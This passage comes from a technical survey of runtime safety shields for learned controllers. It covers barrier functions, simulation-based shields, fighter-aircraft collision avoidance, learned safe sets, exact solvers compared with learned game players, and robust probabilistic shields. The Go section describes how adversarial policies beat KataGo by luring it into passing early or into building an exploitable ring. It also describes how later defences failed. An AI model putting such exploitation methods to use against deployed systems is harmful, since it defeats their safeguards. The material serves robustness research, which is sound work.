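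At each step the shield looks for the control closest to the policy's proposal $u_\pi$ that respects the inequality. For the car this means solving

$$\min_u\ (u - u_\pi)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -v + \frac{v\,u}{b} \ge -\alpha h, \quad u \le b.$$

With $d = 12$, $v = 10$, $b = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, $h$ is 2 and the condition becomes

$$-10 + 2u \ge -2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \ge 4.$$

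If the policy proposes to coast, the shield brakes at 4 m/s² instead. If the policy already brakes at 4.5 m/s², the shield changes nothing. If the policy keeps proposing to drive forward, the vehicle approaches the wall ever more slowly without touching it.

The equations that describe many machines are linear in the control, so the condition on $h$ is too. The shield then solves a *quadratic program*, a standard kind of small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second, even with several controls.

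The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the shield interferes. With $\alpha = 1$, it starts braking a car that coasts at 10 m/s as soon as the wall is 20 metres away, twice the stopping distance. This shield is not permissive, because it blocks coasting even when coasting a little longer would be harmless. With $\alpha = 5$, the car could coast until the wall is 12 metres away. But the proof assumes that the shield corrects the control continuously, while a real computer holds each command until its next update. If it updates only every half second, the car could coast from 12 metres to 7, although it needs 10 to stop.

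Designers have to supply the equations of motion and $h$, which is the harder part. A plausible $h$ can fail. For example, if they require the car to keep a one-second gap, then $h = d - v$. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is again 2, but the condition becomes $-10 + u \ge -2$, which requires braking at at least 8 m/s², more than the brakes can do. The car could still stop in time, but the optimisation has no solution because the designers chose $h$ without accounting for the brakes' limit.

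If the equations of motion are polynomials, software can search for a suitable function automatically. Hobbs and colleagues describe the computation required as moderate to high. They add that the sets found this way may be much smaller than the largest safe set, and that the methods do not generally scale to complicated systems.

A related approach first proves a simple controller safe and then measures how far the policy departs from it. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares a shield of this kind with an earlier one on a four-rotor drone. The earlier shield predicts the drone's next state and checks whether it is safe by evaluating a fourth-degree polynomial in the tilt $\eta$ and rotation rate $\omega$. The newer shield calculates the command that a verified linear controller would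 give, $-0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$, and substitutes it if the network's command differs by more than 0.59.

Across eight control systems, the newer shields used less than half the computing time and about a quarter of the memory, and they intervened less often. An optimisation procedure chooses the threshold, here 0.59, to reduce unnecessary interventions. The formal verification covers the linear controller. Shi and colleagues report that when they evaluated the network and shield together, the shields corrected every unsafe command.

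### Checking the backup by simulation

*Model predictive shielding* needs no advance description of the safe set. It is a form of Simplex in which the switch tests recoverability by simulating a single backup controller for up to $N$ steps after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves that this keeps the system safe.

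Suppose the shield checks the car every tenth of a second, and the policy keeps the car at 10 m/s starting 12 metres from the wall. The first action would bring the car to 11 metres, and a simulation shows that full braking from there would stop it 1 metre from the wall, so the shield allows the action. It also allows the second, which leaves exactly the 10 metres needed to stop. It blocks the third, and the car brakes with full force. Under a barrier function with $\alpha = 1$, the car would have started braking 20 metres from the wall.

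The designers have to supply a model of the motion, a backup controller and a small set of states in which the system can remain. For a car, these are the states in which it is stationary. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but it can circle. Hobbs and colleagues list circling patterns for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft as starting sets. The simulation in effect extends the starting set to every state from which the backup controller can reach it. The computation per step grows only linearly with $N$, and if it doesn't finish in time, the shield can safely refuse the action.

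Bastani's proof assumes that the motion is deterministic and exactly known, that the robot has the obstacles' positions, and that it starts in one of the known safe states. Some of these states are unstable. A pole at rest upright on a cart topples at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani adds a feedback controller to steady it. Hobbs and colleagues mention that simulation also leaves gaps because it tests only separate moments. A car at 10 m/s moves a metre in a tenth of a second, so a simulation with 0.1-second steps can miss a thin post. Designers can prevent this with shorter steps or a margin around each obstacle.

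A backup that only stops the robot can also hinder its task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues keep the same test, but when an action fails it, the shield first searches for a short sequence of actions that makes progress with the task and from which the backup could recover at every step. It ranks these sequences by adding the rewards along the way to the policy's learned estimate of later rewards. If the search finds nothing, the backup takes over. The learned estimate affects only the choice among recoverable sequences, so an error in it can waste time but cannot cause a collision in the model.

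The experiments used 13 simulated tasks, 5 with fixed surroundings and 8 with moving obstacles, and a planning horizon of five steps. On the moving tasks, the dynamic shield intervened about 21 times per attempt on average, against about 90 for the ordinary one, a reduction of 76%. The hardest task puts the goal inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. In one version, the ordinary shield intervened 240 times per attempt and the agent's average reward was −0.9, while the dynamic shield intervened 24 times and the average reward was 13. The ordinary shield's backup kept pushing the agent away from the first opening, and by the end of training most agents using that shield never got through.

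Banerjee and colleagues also report 29% higher rewards on average, but the tasks score rewards on different scales, so the average means little. On three of the five tasks with fixed surroundings, agents earned similar rewards with either shield, although the ordinary shield did slightly better on one. On the other two, agents earned much higher rewards with the dynamic shield. Three methods that discourage violations during training but use no shield had negative rewards on all eight tasks with moving surroundings, because their agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

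Each time the shield intervened, the search took 0.4 seconds on average. A car at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in that time. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to shorten the search considerably. Their method also requires a perfect deterministic model, which is available in simulation but not for driving on a real road.

### Results from fighter aircraft

The clearest evidence that such a system works outside the laboratory comes from a shield that overrides human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

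The system resembles Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It has one backup manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up, which it begins at the last moment. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and shields for learned policies must meet the same requirement of minimum interference. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service.

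The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, so the system addresses the main cause of these deaths. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of such accidents, which falls short of an absolute guarantee. According to the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, so the shield's environment model depends on both being accurate.

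A more recent test used a shield closer to those for learned policies. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights with the shield installed on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI pilot can also fly. In these tests, in September 2024, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. The shield continually simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and used the smallest margin to any limit during that turn as $h$.

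Instead of solving an optimisation, the shield mixes the pilot's command with the backup's,

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h},$$

where $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the backup begins to matter. At $h = 0$ the backup has full control. For the car with 2 metres to spare, $\beta = 1$ per metre and a policy that coasts, $\lambda$ would be about 0.14 and the car would brake at 0.7 m/s². Singletary and colleagues prove that in the model the mixture never leaves the safe set. They chose it because optimising would have required them to calculate how $h$ changes with every part of the state, which becomes expensive for a model as large as an aircraft's.

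The shield enforced limits on altitude, position and the force on the pilot in 14 tests over five flights, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then dive below the lower one. In another, the force had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. In their model, the force follows the command with a delay but never overshoots, so capping the command at 4 g should have been enough. The measured force still exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, which was harmless in the test but is a violation the proof rules out.

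Neither system supervised a neural network in these flights. The proof for the X-62 does not depend on who or what gives the commands, so it would also apply to a learned pilot. A pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable stand-in for a bad policy, but fourteen tests are too few to estimate how often such a shield would fail.

### Learning the safe set

If no formula is available and a grid would be too large, designers can train a neural network to represent the barrier function or the value function. Training adjusts the network at sampled states where it breaks a condition, for example where a learned $h$ is positive at an unsafe state or where no permitted control satisfies the inequality on the rate of change of $h$. The memory required depends on the size of the network rather than the number of grid points.

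Miller and colleagues trained networks to choose between the policy and the backup, which amounts to learning the boundary of a safe set. Their largest task, a fleet of four aircraft following a leader, has 30 dimensions. A grid with only 10 points along each dimension would have $10^{30}$ points, but their network has about 650,000 parameters. The table compares their approach with a switch that calculates reachable states, for the starting conditions on which they trained the networks.

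| Task | Share of time the policy was in control: reachable states | Learned switch | Time per decision: reachable states | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 12% | 54% | 5 ms | 4 ms |
| Turning vehicle | 36% | 53% | 40 ms | 3 ms |
| Turning vehicle with an obstacle | 78% | 53% | 97 ms | 3 ms |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 65% | 89% | 193 ms | 4 ms |
| Fleet of four | 54% | 47% | 876 ms | 6 ms |

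The learned switch was faster on all five tasks and left the policy in control for longer on three of them. Miller and colleagues also prove that if the penalty for violations is large enough and a safe switch exists, the switch that earns the most reward is safe. The theorem applies only to an optimal switch, which training is not guaranteed to find. The researchers kept the best of the networks that had been safe in simulation.

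These networks had no violations in 100 randomised runs per task. If the runs are independent and typical of later use, this supports 95% confidence that the switch fails in fewer than about 3% of runs. Hobbs and colleagues cite a stricter standard for commercial aviation, which allows catastrophic failures no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

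A learned barrier function has the same weakness, because meeting the conditions at millions of sampled states does not prove that it meets them at the states in between. Suppose a network overestimates the car's margin by half a metre in some state. When the network's $h$ reaches zero, the shield starts full braking, but the car has half a metre less than it needs to stop, and it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. If someone could prove that the error never exceeds half a metre, the shield could brake half a metre earlier. Such a proof has to cover every state, which for large networks requires much of the computation that learning was meant to avoid.

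The safety proof still holds when part of the shield is learned, provided the shield checks the learned part's results before relying on them. Bastani suggests training the part of the backup that brings a robot to rest, because a good way to stop a running robot is hard to write by hand. Before each action, the shield simulates what this learned backup would do. If the simulation ends in a fall, the shield blocks the action and continues with the recovery it has already checked. A badly trained backup therefore slows the robot unnecessarily, but it cannot make the robot unsafe as long as the robot behaves as the model predicts.

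## Exact play beside learned play: evidence from board games

A shield for a car or an aircraft can fail because its environment model is wrong. A program that has the rules of chess or Go has a perfect environment model, because the rules fix every legal move and its result, both players see the whole board, and nothing is random. If the program plays a bad move, the fault is in its computation, either because it searched too little or because training left it with a wrong estimate. Some games, and the endgames of others, are also small enough for exact search, so researchers can count a learned player's mistakes there instead of inferring them from its results.

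With best play on both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, count a move as an error if it makes this result worse for the player who made it. Any other move is a *correct move*, which preserves a forced win or draw if the player has one. In a lost position every move is correct, because the result cannot get worse.

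A shield that allowed exactly the correct moves would be permissive, and a player behind it would never spoil a result but might still fail to win. In chess, a player with a winning position can often move a piece back and forth, keeping the win each time without delivering checkmate, until the repetition or fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. The shield enforces the safety property of keeping the win, but not the liveness property of eventually delivering checkmate.

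### Endgame tablebases

A chess tablebase lists the result under best play for every position with up to a fixed number of pieces, kings included. Its builders run the backward algorithm from finished games to find all the won and lost positions, and the rest are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the builders complete the smaller tables first. Some tables also store the number of moves to checkmate, and a winning player who lowers that number at every turn cannot repeat a position.

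A tablebase gives perfect play by lookup for the positions it covers. If the board has even one piece more than the table allows, the position has no entry, and the program must search ahead for lines in which captures may bring the game into the table.

Exact play has been extended only slowly to positions with more pieces because the tables grow so fast. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) lists 24,692 positions with king and rook against king in which a player who is not already lost can make a mistake, and 2.4 million when the other side also has a rook. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2016 that the proprietary seven-piece tablebases of the time took up more than 100 terabytes. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free seven-piece set, according to revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Haque and colleagues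 still gave seven pieces as the limit, whereas a game of chess starts with 32.

### Learned players against exact answers

Most learned players that researchers have compared with exact answers follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. A tree search then looks ahead, mostly along the moves that these outputs favour. Each step of the search, called a *simulation* or *visit*, typically adds one position to the tree. The search leaves out most continuations, so it is not exact.

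Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of this design, on three- and four-piece endgames. They used a strong network from 2021 and a weak one from early in training. With 400 simulations per move, the strong network made no mistakes with three pieces. The table shows total mistakes across six kinds of four-piece endgame, which together have 20.6 million positions.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
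|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

One mistake in about 29,000 positions is an excellent record, but a tablebase makes none, and these positions come from the simplest part of chess. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a thesis on the same subject, extends the work to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises the findings on these endgames as showing that some of the difficult ones are far beyond even the strongest available network with deep search.

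A little more search can also make play worse. In one position, Leela's network ranked the winning move first, but the search switched to a drawing move and did not settle on the win until after about 2,700 simulations. In another, the network and the search both chose a drawing move at first, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it.

Husna and Müller ran a similar test on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Nobody can solve a full game of Go, but in some late positions uncapturable stones divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results exactly. On 22 hard puzzles of this kind, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. On 126 mostly easier positions, which arose when the solver played out some of the puzzles, it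 found one 98% of the time with 100 visits. When it played such positions to the end against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games. A small error rate per move adds up over a game, as do the small risks a shield tolerates at each step.

With the strong network, more search at first raised the success rate and then lowered it. In one puzzle with a single winning move, nearly all of the search beyond 25,600 visits went into a losing move.

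In smaller games, a solver can check a learned player's choices from the first move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. In 60 games of Connect Four against itself, the standard player chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it missed at least once in every game. On average, the first miss came within the first two moves.

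This figure probably understates how many of its moves were correct, since the solver rates a quick win above a slow one. But in a sample game the position swung between won, drawn and lost, so some of the misses were real errors.

The Chomp results don't have this complication, because the solver distinguishes only winning moves from losing ones. On a 10-by-11 board, the standard player found a winning move in 47% of the positions that had one. On square boards it played perfectly in the sample games, perhaps because a simple rule wins there. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After that, whenever the opponent moves in the row or the column, the first player makes the same move in the other.

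Kong and colleagues also trained a version that received the solver's answers as extra training targets. On the 10-by-11 board, it played all 60 games without an error. But from random starting positions, it missed the winning move in 6 of 35. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish a *champion*, which plays well enough to win from the usual starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the right move in any legal position. The 60 error-free games are evidence only that this version is a champion.

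Zhou and Riis studied Nim, which is trivial for a conventional program. Two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program can work out who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses, because any move makes at least one count odd and the opponent can always make them all even again. For example, heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 are 001, 010, 100, 100 and 011 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

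Their AlphaZero-style player became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps. Evenness is hard to learn because it depends on every heap at once. If one heap of unknown size is covered, the others give no information about who will win, whereas half a chessboard usually gives some idea of who is ahead. Neural networks are poor at learning such functions, and on large boards the value output was no better than guessing. Zhou and Riis also describe chess positions in which Leela has trouble finding the winning move for a similar reason.

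Learned players often make errors in rare positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023), an AlphaZero player drew every game of tic-tac-toe that it should have drawn, but its value output was badly wrong in many positions, mainly ones that had appeared rarely or never in training. Similarly, when Haque and colleagues grouped endgame positions by the number of moves to checkmate (for a draw, the longest checkmate that a losing move would allow), Leela's network without search tended to make mistakes more often in the smaller groups. With queen against rook, only 3.4% of the test positions were draws, and the network without search made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Rare errors barely affect an average, but an opponent can look for them and steer the game towards them.

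### A rule against passing too early

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a *chain*, and the empty points next to a chain are its *liberties*. A player captures a chain by filling its last liberty. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against that copy. Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs.

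The opponent won by getting KataGo to pass. KataGo would surround most of the board, with a few of the opponent's stones scattered inside. Human players would agree that those stones were as good as captured and remove them before counting. But under the computer rules used here, all stones still on the board count as alive, and an empty area touching both colours counts for neither player. KataGo had plenty of time to capture the stray stones but passed instead. The opponent then passed too and won with the one small corner it held. KataGo had trained under these rules, and its options for human-style scoring were off, so the pass was a real mistake.

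Wang and colleagues added a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own *pass-alive territory*. The rule also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it would fill its own liberties. A group of stones is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. Pass-alive territory is an area bordered only by such groups, where the opponent has too little room to build a group that would survive.

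KataGo identifies pass-alive groups with an algorithm that Benson published in 1976. For Black's stones, it works as follows:

1. List all of Black's chains and all the regions between them. A region is a connected set of points without black stones, though it may contain white ones.
2. Call a region *vital* to a neighbouring chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain.
3. Discard every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
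4. Discard every region that borders a discarded chain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining chains are pass-alive.

Suppose chains A and B share two one-point regions, and one of these points also touches a chain C that has no other vital region. The first round discards C and then the region it touches. A and B now have one vital region each, so the second round discards them too. Discarding them is correct because White could capture C and then attack A and B through the gap.

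The proof assumes the usual rule that players may not take the last liberty of their own stones unless the move captures something. To capture a surviving chain, White must fill every empty point in at least two vital regions. In the first surviving region that White tries to fill completely, the last white stone would have no liberties, because only surviving black chains border the region. It would not capture any of those chains, because each still has a liberty in another vital region. The move is therefore illegal, so White can never capture a surviving chain.

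The algorithm is fast because each round before the last discards at least one chain. A standard board has 361 points, so a few hundred passes are always enough, and in practice only a few are needed. The algorithm can ignore the order of moves because Black makes none. Like the backward algorithm, it removes items from a set until nothing more needs removing, but it starts with the chains on one board instead of the set of all possible boards.

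It is much harder to determine whether a group can survive if its owner answers each attack. Players may fill 20 empty points around a group in up to 20!, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, different orders, even before any captures reopen points. In general, no known method avoids the exponential growth of such a search. The passing rule avoids the search by requiring that a group survive even if its owner never answers an attack, which is stricter than necessary. Many groups that any strong player would consider safe aren't pass-alive, because their owner would have to answer at least one attack. KataGo has to keep playing when such a group is on the board.

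### What the rule achieved

The rule stopped the attack, and the opponent that had won by passing lost all 1,000 games against the defended KataGo. The defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits, and 456 of 1,000 when neither used search. Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong, but over 1,000 games each, both results suggest that the rule slightly weakens KataGo.

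Part of that drawback may come from *seki*, in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Black can win by 8.5 points by passing, but the rule forbids the pass because the groups in the seki are not pass-alive. The defended KataGo plays into the seki, loses its stones there, and White wins by 25.5 points. One newly trained opponent consistently set up such positions to beat the defended version, but it lost to the original. The rule rests on the assumption that playing on never does harm. A shield for the hot-water tank would have the same flaw if it kept the valve shut until the tank ran dry.

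Wang and colleagues found a more serious failure, unrelated to passing, when they repeated their training against the defended KataGo, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The new opponent won all 1,048 games when the defended KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when it used 4,096 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting.

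The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it, because the network misjudges whether the ring is safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The passing rule did not cause this weakness, since the same opponent won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo. More search reduced the problem, but even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the original KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

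The rule's proof guaranteed that no opponent, however it trained, could make the defended KataGo lose by passing too soon. But the proof covered only the decision of when to pass, and KataGo also has to choose where to play on every other turn. Benson's algorithm would not have helped with those choices. It would have correctly classified the ring as not pass-alive, but in the middle of a game that is true of nearly every group. A rule against leaving such groups on the board would forbid almost all normal play.

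### Later defences

No later defence came with a proof. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a May 2023 KataGo network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each finished program. They gave the defenders 65,536 visits per move.

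The first was KataGo's own approach after another year of such training. Its network from May 2024 lost 56% of games. The second was nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender in turn. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, but it lost 42% of games to the last one, which had been trained with about a quarter as much computation. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. That program lost 78% of games.

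In all three cases the successful attack was another version of the ring. Human players would see only slight differences between the versions and wouldn't find any of them hard to defend against. Attackers needed more computation than before, and some succeeded only against shallow search. One beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but that new attacks have so far always succeeded. They think training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

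This makes it hard to judge defences that researchers have tested only on old attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. In 24 recorded games by the ring attacker, a measure of the attack's success was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for theirs. Their network was clearly better at recognising rings, but the attacker had trained against KataGo. The experiment did not include a new attacker trained against their own network, the test that all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences failed.

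## When the environment model is learned, wrong or only partly observed

The rules of a board game give a program a perfect environment model, but driving on a road has no rules that do this. Suppose the car approaches a wall at 10 m/s. In its shield's model, the brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs $10^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ metres to stop. When the wall is 12 metres away, the shield lets the car coast for another 2 metres and then brakes with full force. But the road is wet, and the tyres have only enough grip to slow the car by 3 m/s². The car now needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. Braking at 12 metres would have reduced the impact speed to 5.3 m/s but not prevented the crash.

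The shield made no mistake about its model. Its proof holds for every car that can brake at 5 m/s², and this car cannot.

Designers can lack different kinds of knowledge, and the remedies differ. They may know every possible outcome but not how likely each one is. They may have an accurate model but no reliable way to tell which state the system is in. Or the model may leave out an outcome or a variable, as this one leaves out wet roads.

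### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Suppose a drone's designers know every cell a gust could push it into but have to estimate the probabilities from test flights. The simplest method is to treat the observed frequencies as exact. If a gust never occurred in 100 trials, the model gives it a probability of zero, even though a gust with a true probability of 3% fails to appear in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

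An interval model stores a lower and an upper limit for each probability, and the limits are far apart where data are scarce. The shield uses the worst combination of values within these limits. In the following example, flying north can lead to a crash, to a risky cell from which the drone has at least a 20% chance of crashing later, or to a clear cell with no further risk.

| Outcome of flying north | Observed frequency | Range | Worst case |
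|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 4% | 2–8% | 8% |
| Risky cell | 18% | 10–30% | 30% |
| Clear cell | 78% | 60–90% | 62% |

To find the worst case, the algorithm first gives every outcome its lowest possible probability, which totals 72% here. It then adds the remaining 28% to the worst outcome until that reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. The observed frequencies give a risk of $0.04 + 0.18 \cdot 0.2 = 7.6\%$, and the worst case gives $0.08 + 0.30 \cdot 0.2 = 14\%$. With a risk limit of 10%, the shield stops the drone from flying north only if it uses the ranges instead of the observed frequencies.

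Over several steps, the computation is the one for an ordinary MDP with an opponent added. The agent picks the action, and the opponent picks the probabilities from the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that the ranges allow:

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

Such a model is called a robust MDP. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute shields for robust MDPs that also limit the total risk of a run, which simpler probabilistic shields do not. The shield tracks the remaining budget of permitted risk. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each state that might follow, and the worst-case average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. In the earlier example, where action A was harmless and action B led to disaster with probability 0.1, an agent with a budget of 0.1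 uses all of it on its first B and must choose A from then on.

Now suppose the designers know only that B's risk lies between 6% and 14%. B no longer fits the budget, because its risk could be as high as 14%. The agent may still choose at random between B and A, provided it picks B with a probability of at most $0.1/0.14$, or about 71%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe for all probabilities within the ranges. They also prove that a safe policy loses little or no reward under the shield, and none if the risk values are exact.

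The true probabilities also have to lie within the ranges, and no finite sample can make that certain. The ranges are therefore chosen so that, with 95% confidence, all of them are correct at once. The resulting guarantee is statistical and covers every policy. It requires a lot of data because each range must be almost certain to be correct. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 trials, a single range at 95% confidence has an upper limit of 0.37%. In a model with 1,000 transitions, each range can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, which raises the upper limit to 1.1%. With only 100 trials, it would be 10%.

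Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man maze, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With small and medium samples, shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety, though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level wherever they existed. With too few samples, none existed because the probability ranges were so wide that no policy could satisfy the specification in the worst case. With more data, the rewards of agents with robust shields rose towards those of an agent whose shield had the exact probabilities.

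The proof supports these results better than the measurements do. The researchers checked safety on 15 episodes for each of three training runs, and even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the true violation rate could still be 6%. They also sampled from a simulator in which they could try any action in any state as often as they liked, which is rarely possible with a real machine.

### Learning from old data, or while acting

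Sometimes the only data are records of what an earlier policy did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* computes an interval model from such a dataset and allows an action only if the worst-case risk afterwards stays below a threshold. The method requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. Its ranges contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence. It calculates them with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that gives wider ranges for rare events. For the outcome that never occurred in 1,000 trials, the upper limit at the same confidence as before would be about 7% instead of 1.1%.

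The experiments compared methods for improving on the earlier policy, with and without the shield, in four simulated tasks. Each experiment ran 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small datasets never reached the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded policies stayed out of the holes while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions.

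However, the thresholds were generous, allowing a 20% risk at each decision in three of the four tasks. Like most probabilistic shields, this one also ignores risks the agent has already survived. The theorem assumes that every state has an action with a risk below the threshold. Where none exists, the software allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, and the guarantee no longer applies.

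An agent with no earlier data has to collect it while acting. In Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 episodes, an algorithm updates the interval model from the agent's experience and computes a new shield.

A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement by blocking untried actions, because the agent then can't gather data on them. Brorholt and colleagues saw agents get stuck like this, so they let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and take a random action. This allows the agent to try blocked actions, but it also means that the shield offers no guarantee during training. Their standard method for updating the ranges also has no stated confidence level, although its estimates converge to the true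 probabilities if the agent keeps trying everything.

The measured results were mixed. In most of the five simulated environments, the agent committed about as many violations during training as an agent whose shield had the exact probabilities. The final policies depended heavily on the lookahead. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carried a risk at each of its 100 steps. In another, it collected rewards near a gravity well. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

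| Lookahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In a third environment, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. The shield's limit was 5%, but the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised this to 12.9%, and updating it every 2,000 lowered it to 7.0%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and flies it often. The ranges along that route become narrow, so under worst-case assumptions it looks safer than better routes with little data, and the shield then keeps the agent on it.

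### When the shield cannot tell where the agent is

Accurate probabilities don't help much if the shield looks up the wrong state. Suppose the car that moves in whole cells is travelling at speed 3 in fog and could be 9 or 10 cells from the wall. As with the three-cell distance bands, the shield must block acceleration but can let the car hold its speed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields that track every state compatible with what the agent has done and observed. After each action, the algorithm lists all the states that could follow from any state in the current set, then removes those that could not have produced the latest observation. For example, if the car holds its speed, it will be 6 or 7 cells from the wall, and a sensor that can tell these distances apart reduces the set to a single state.

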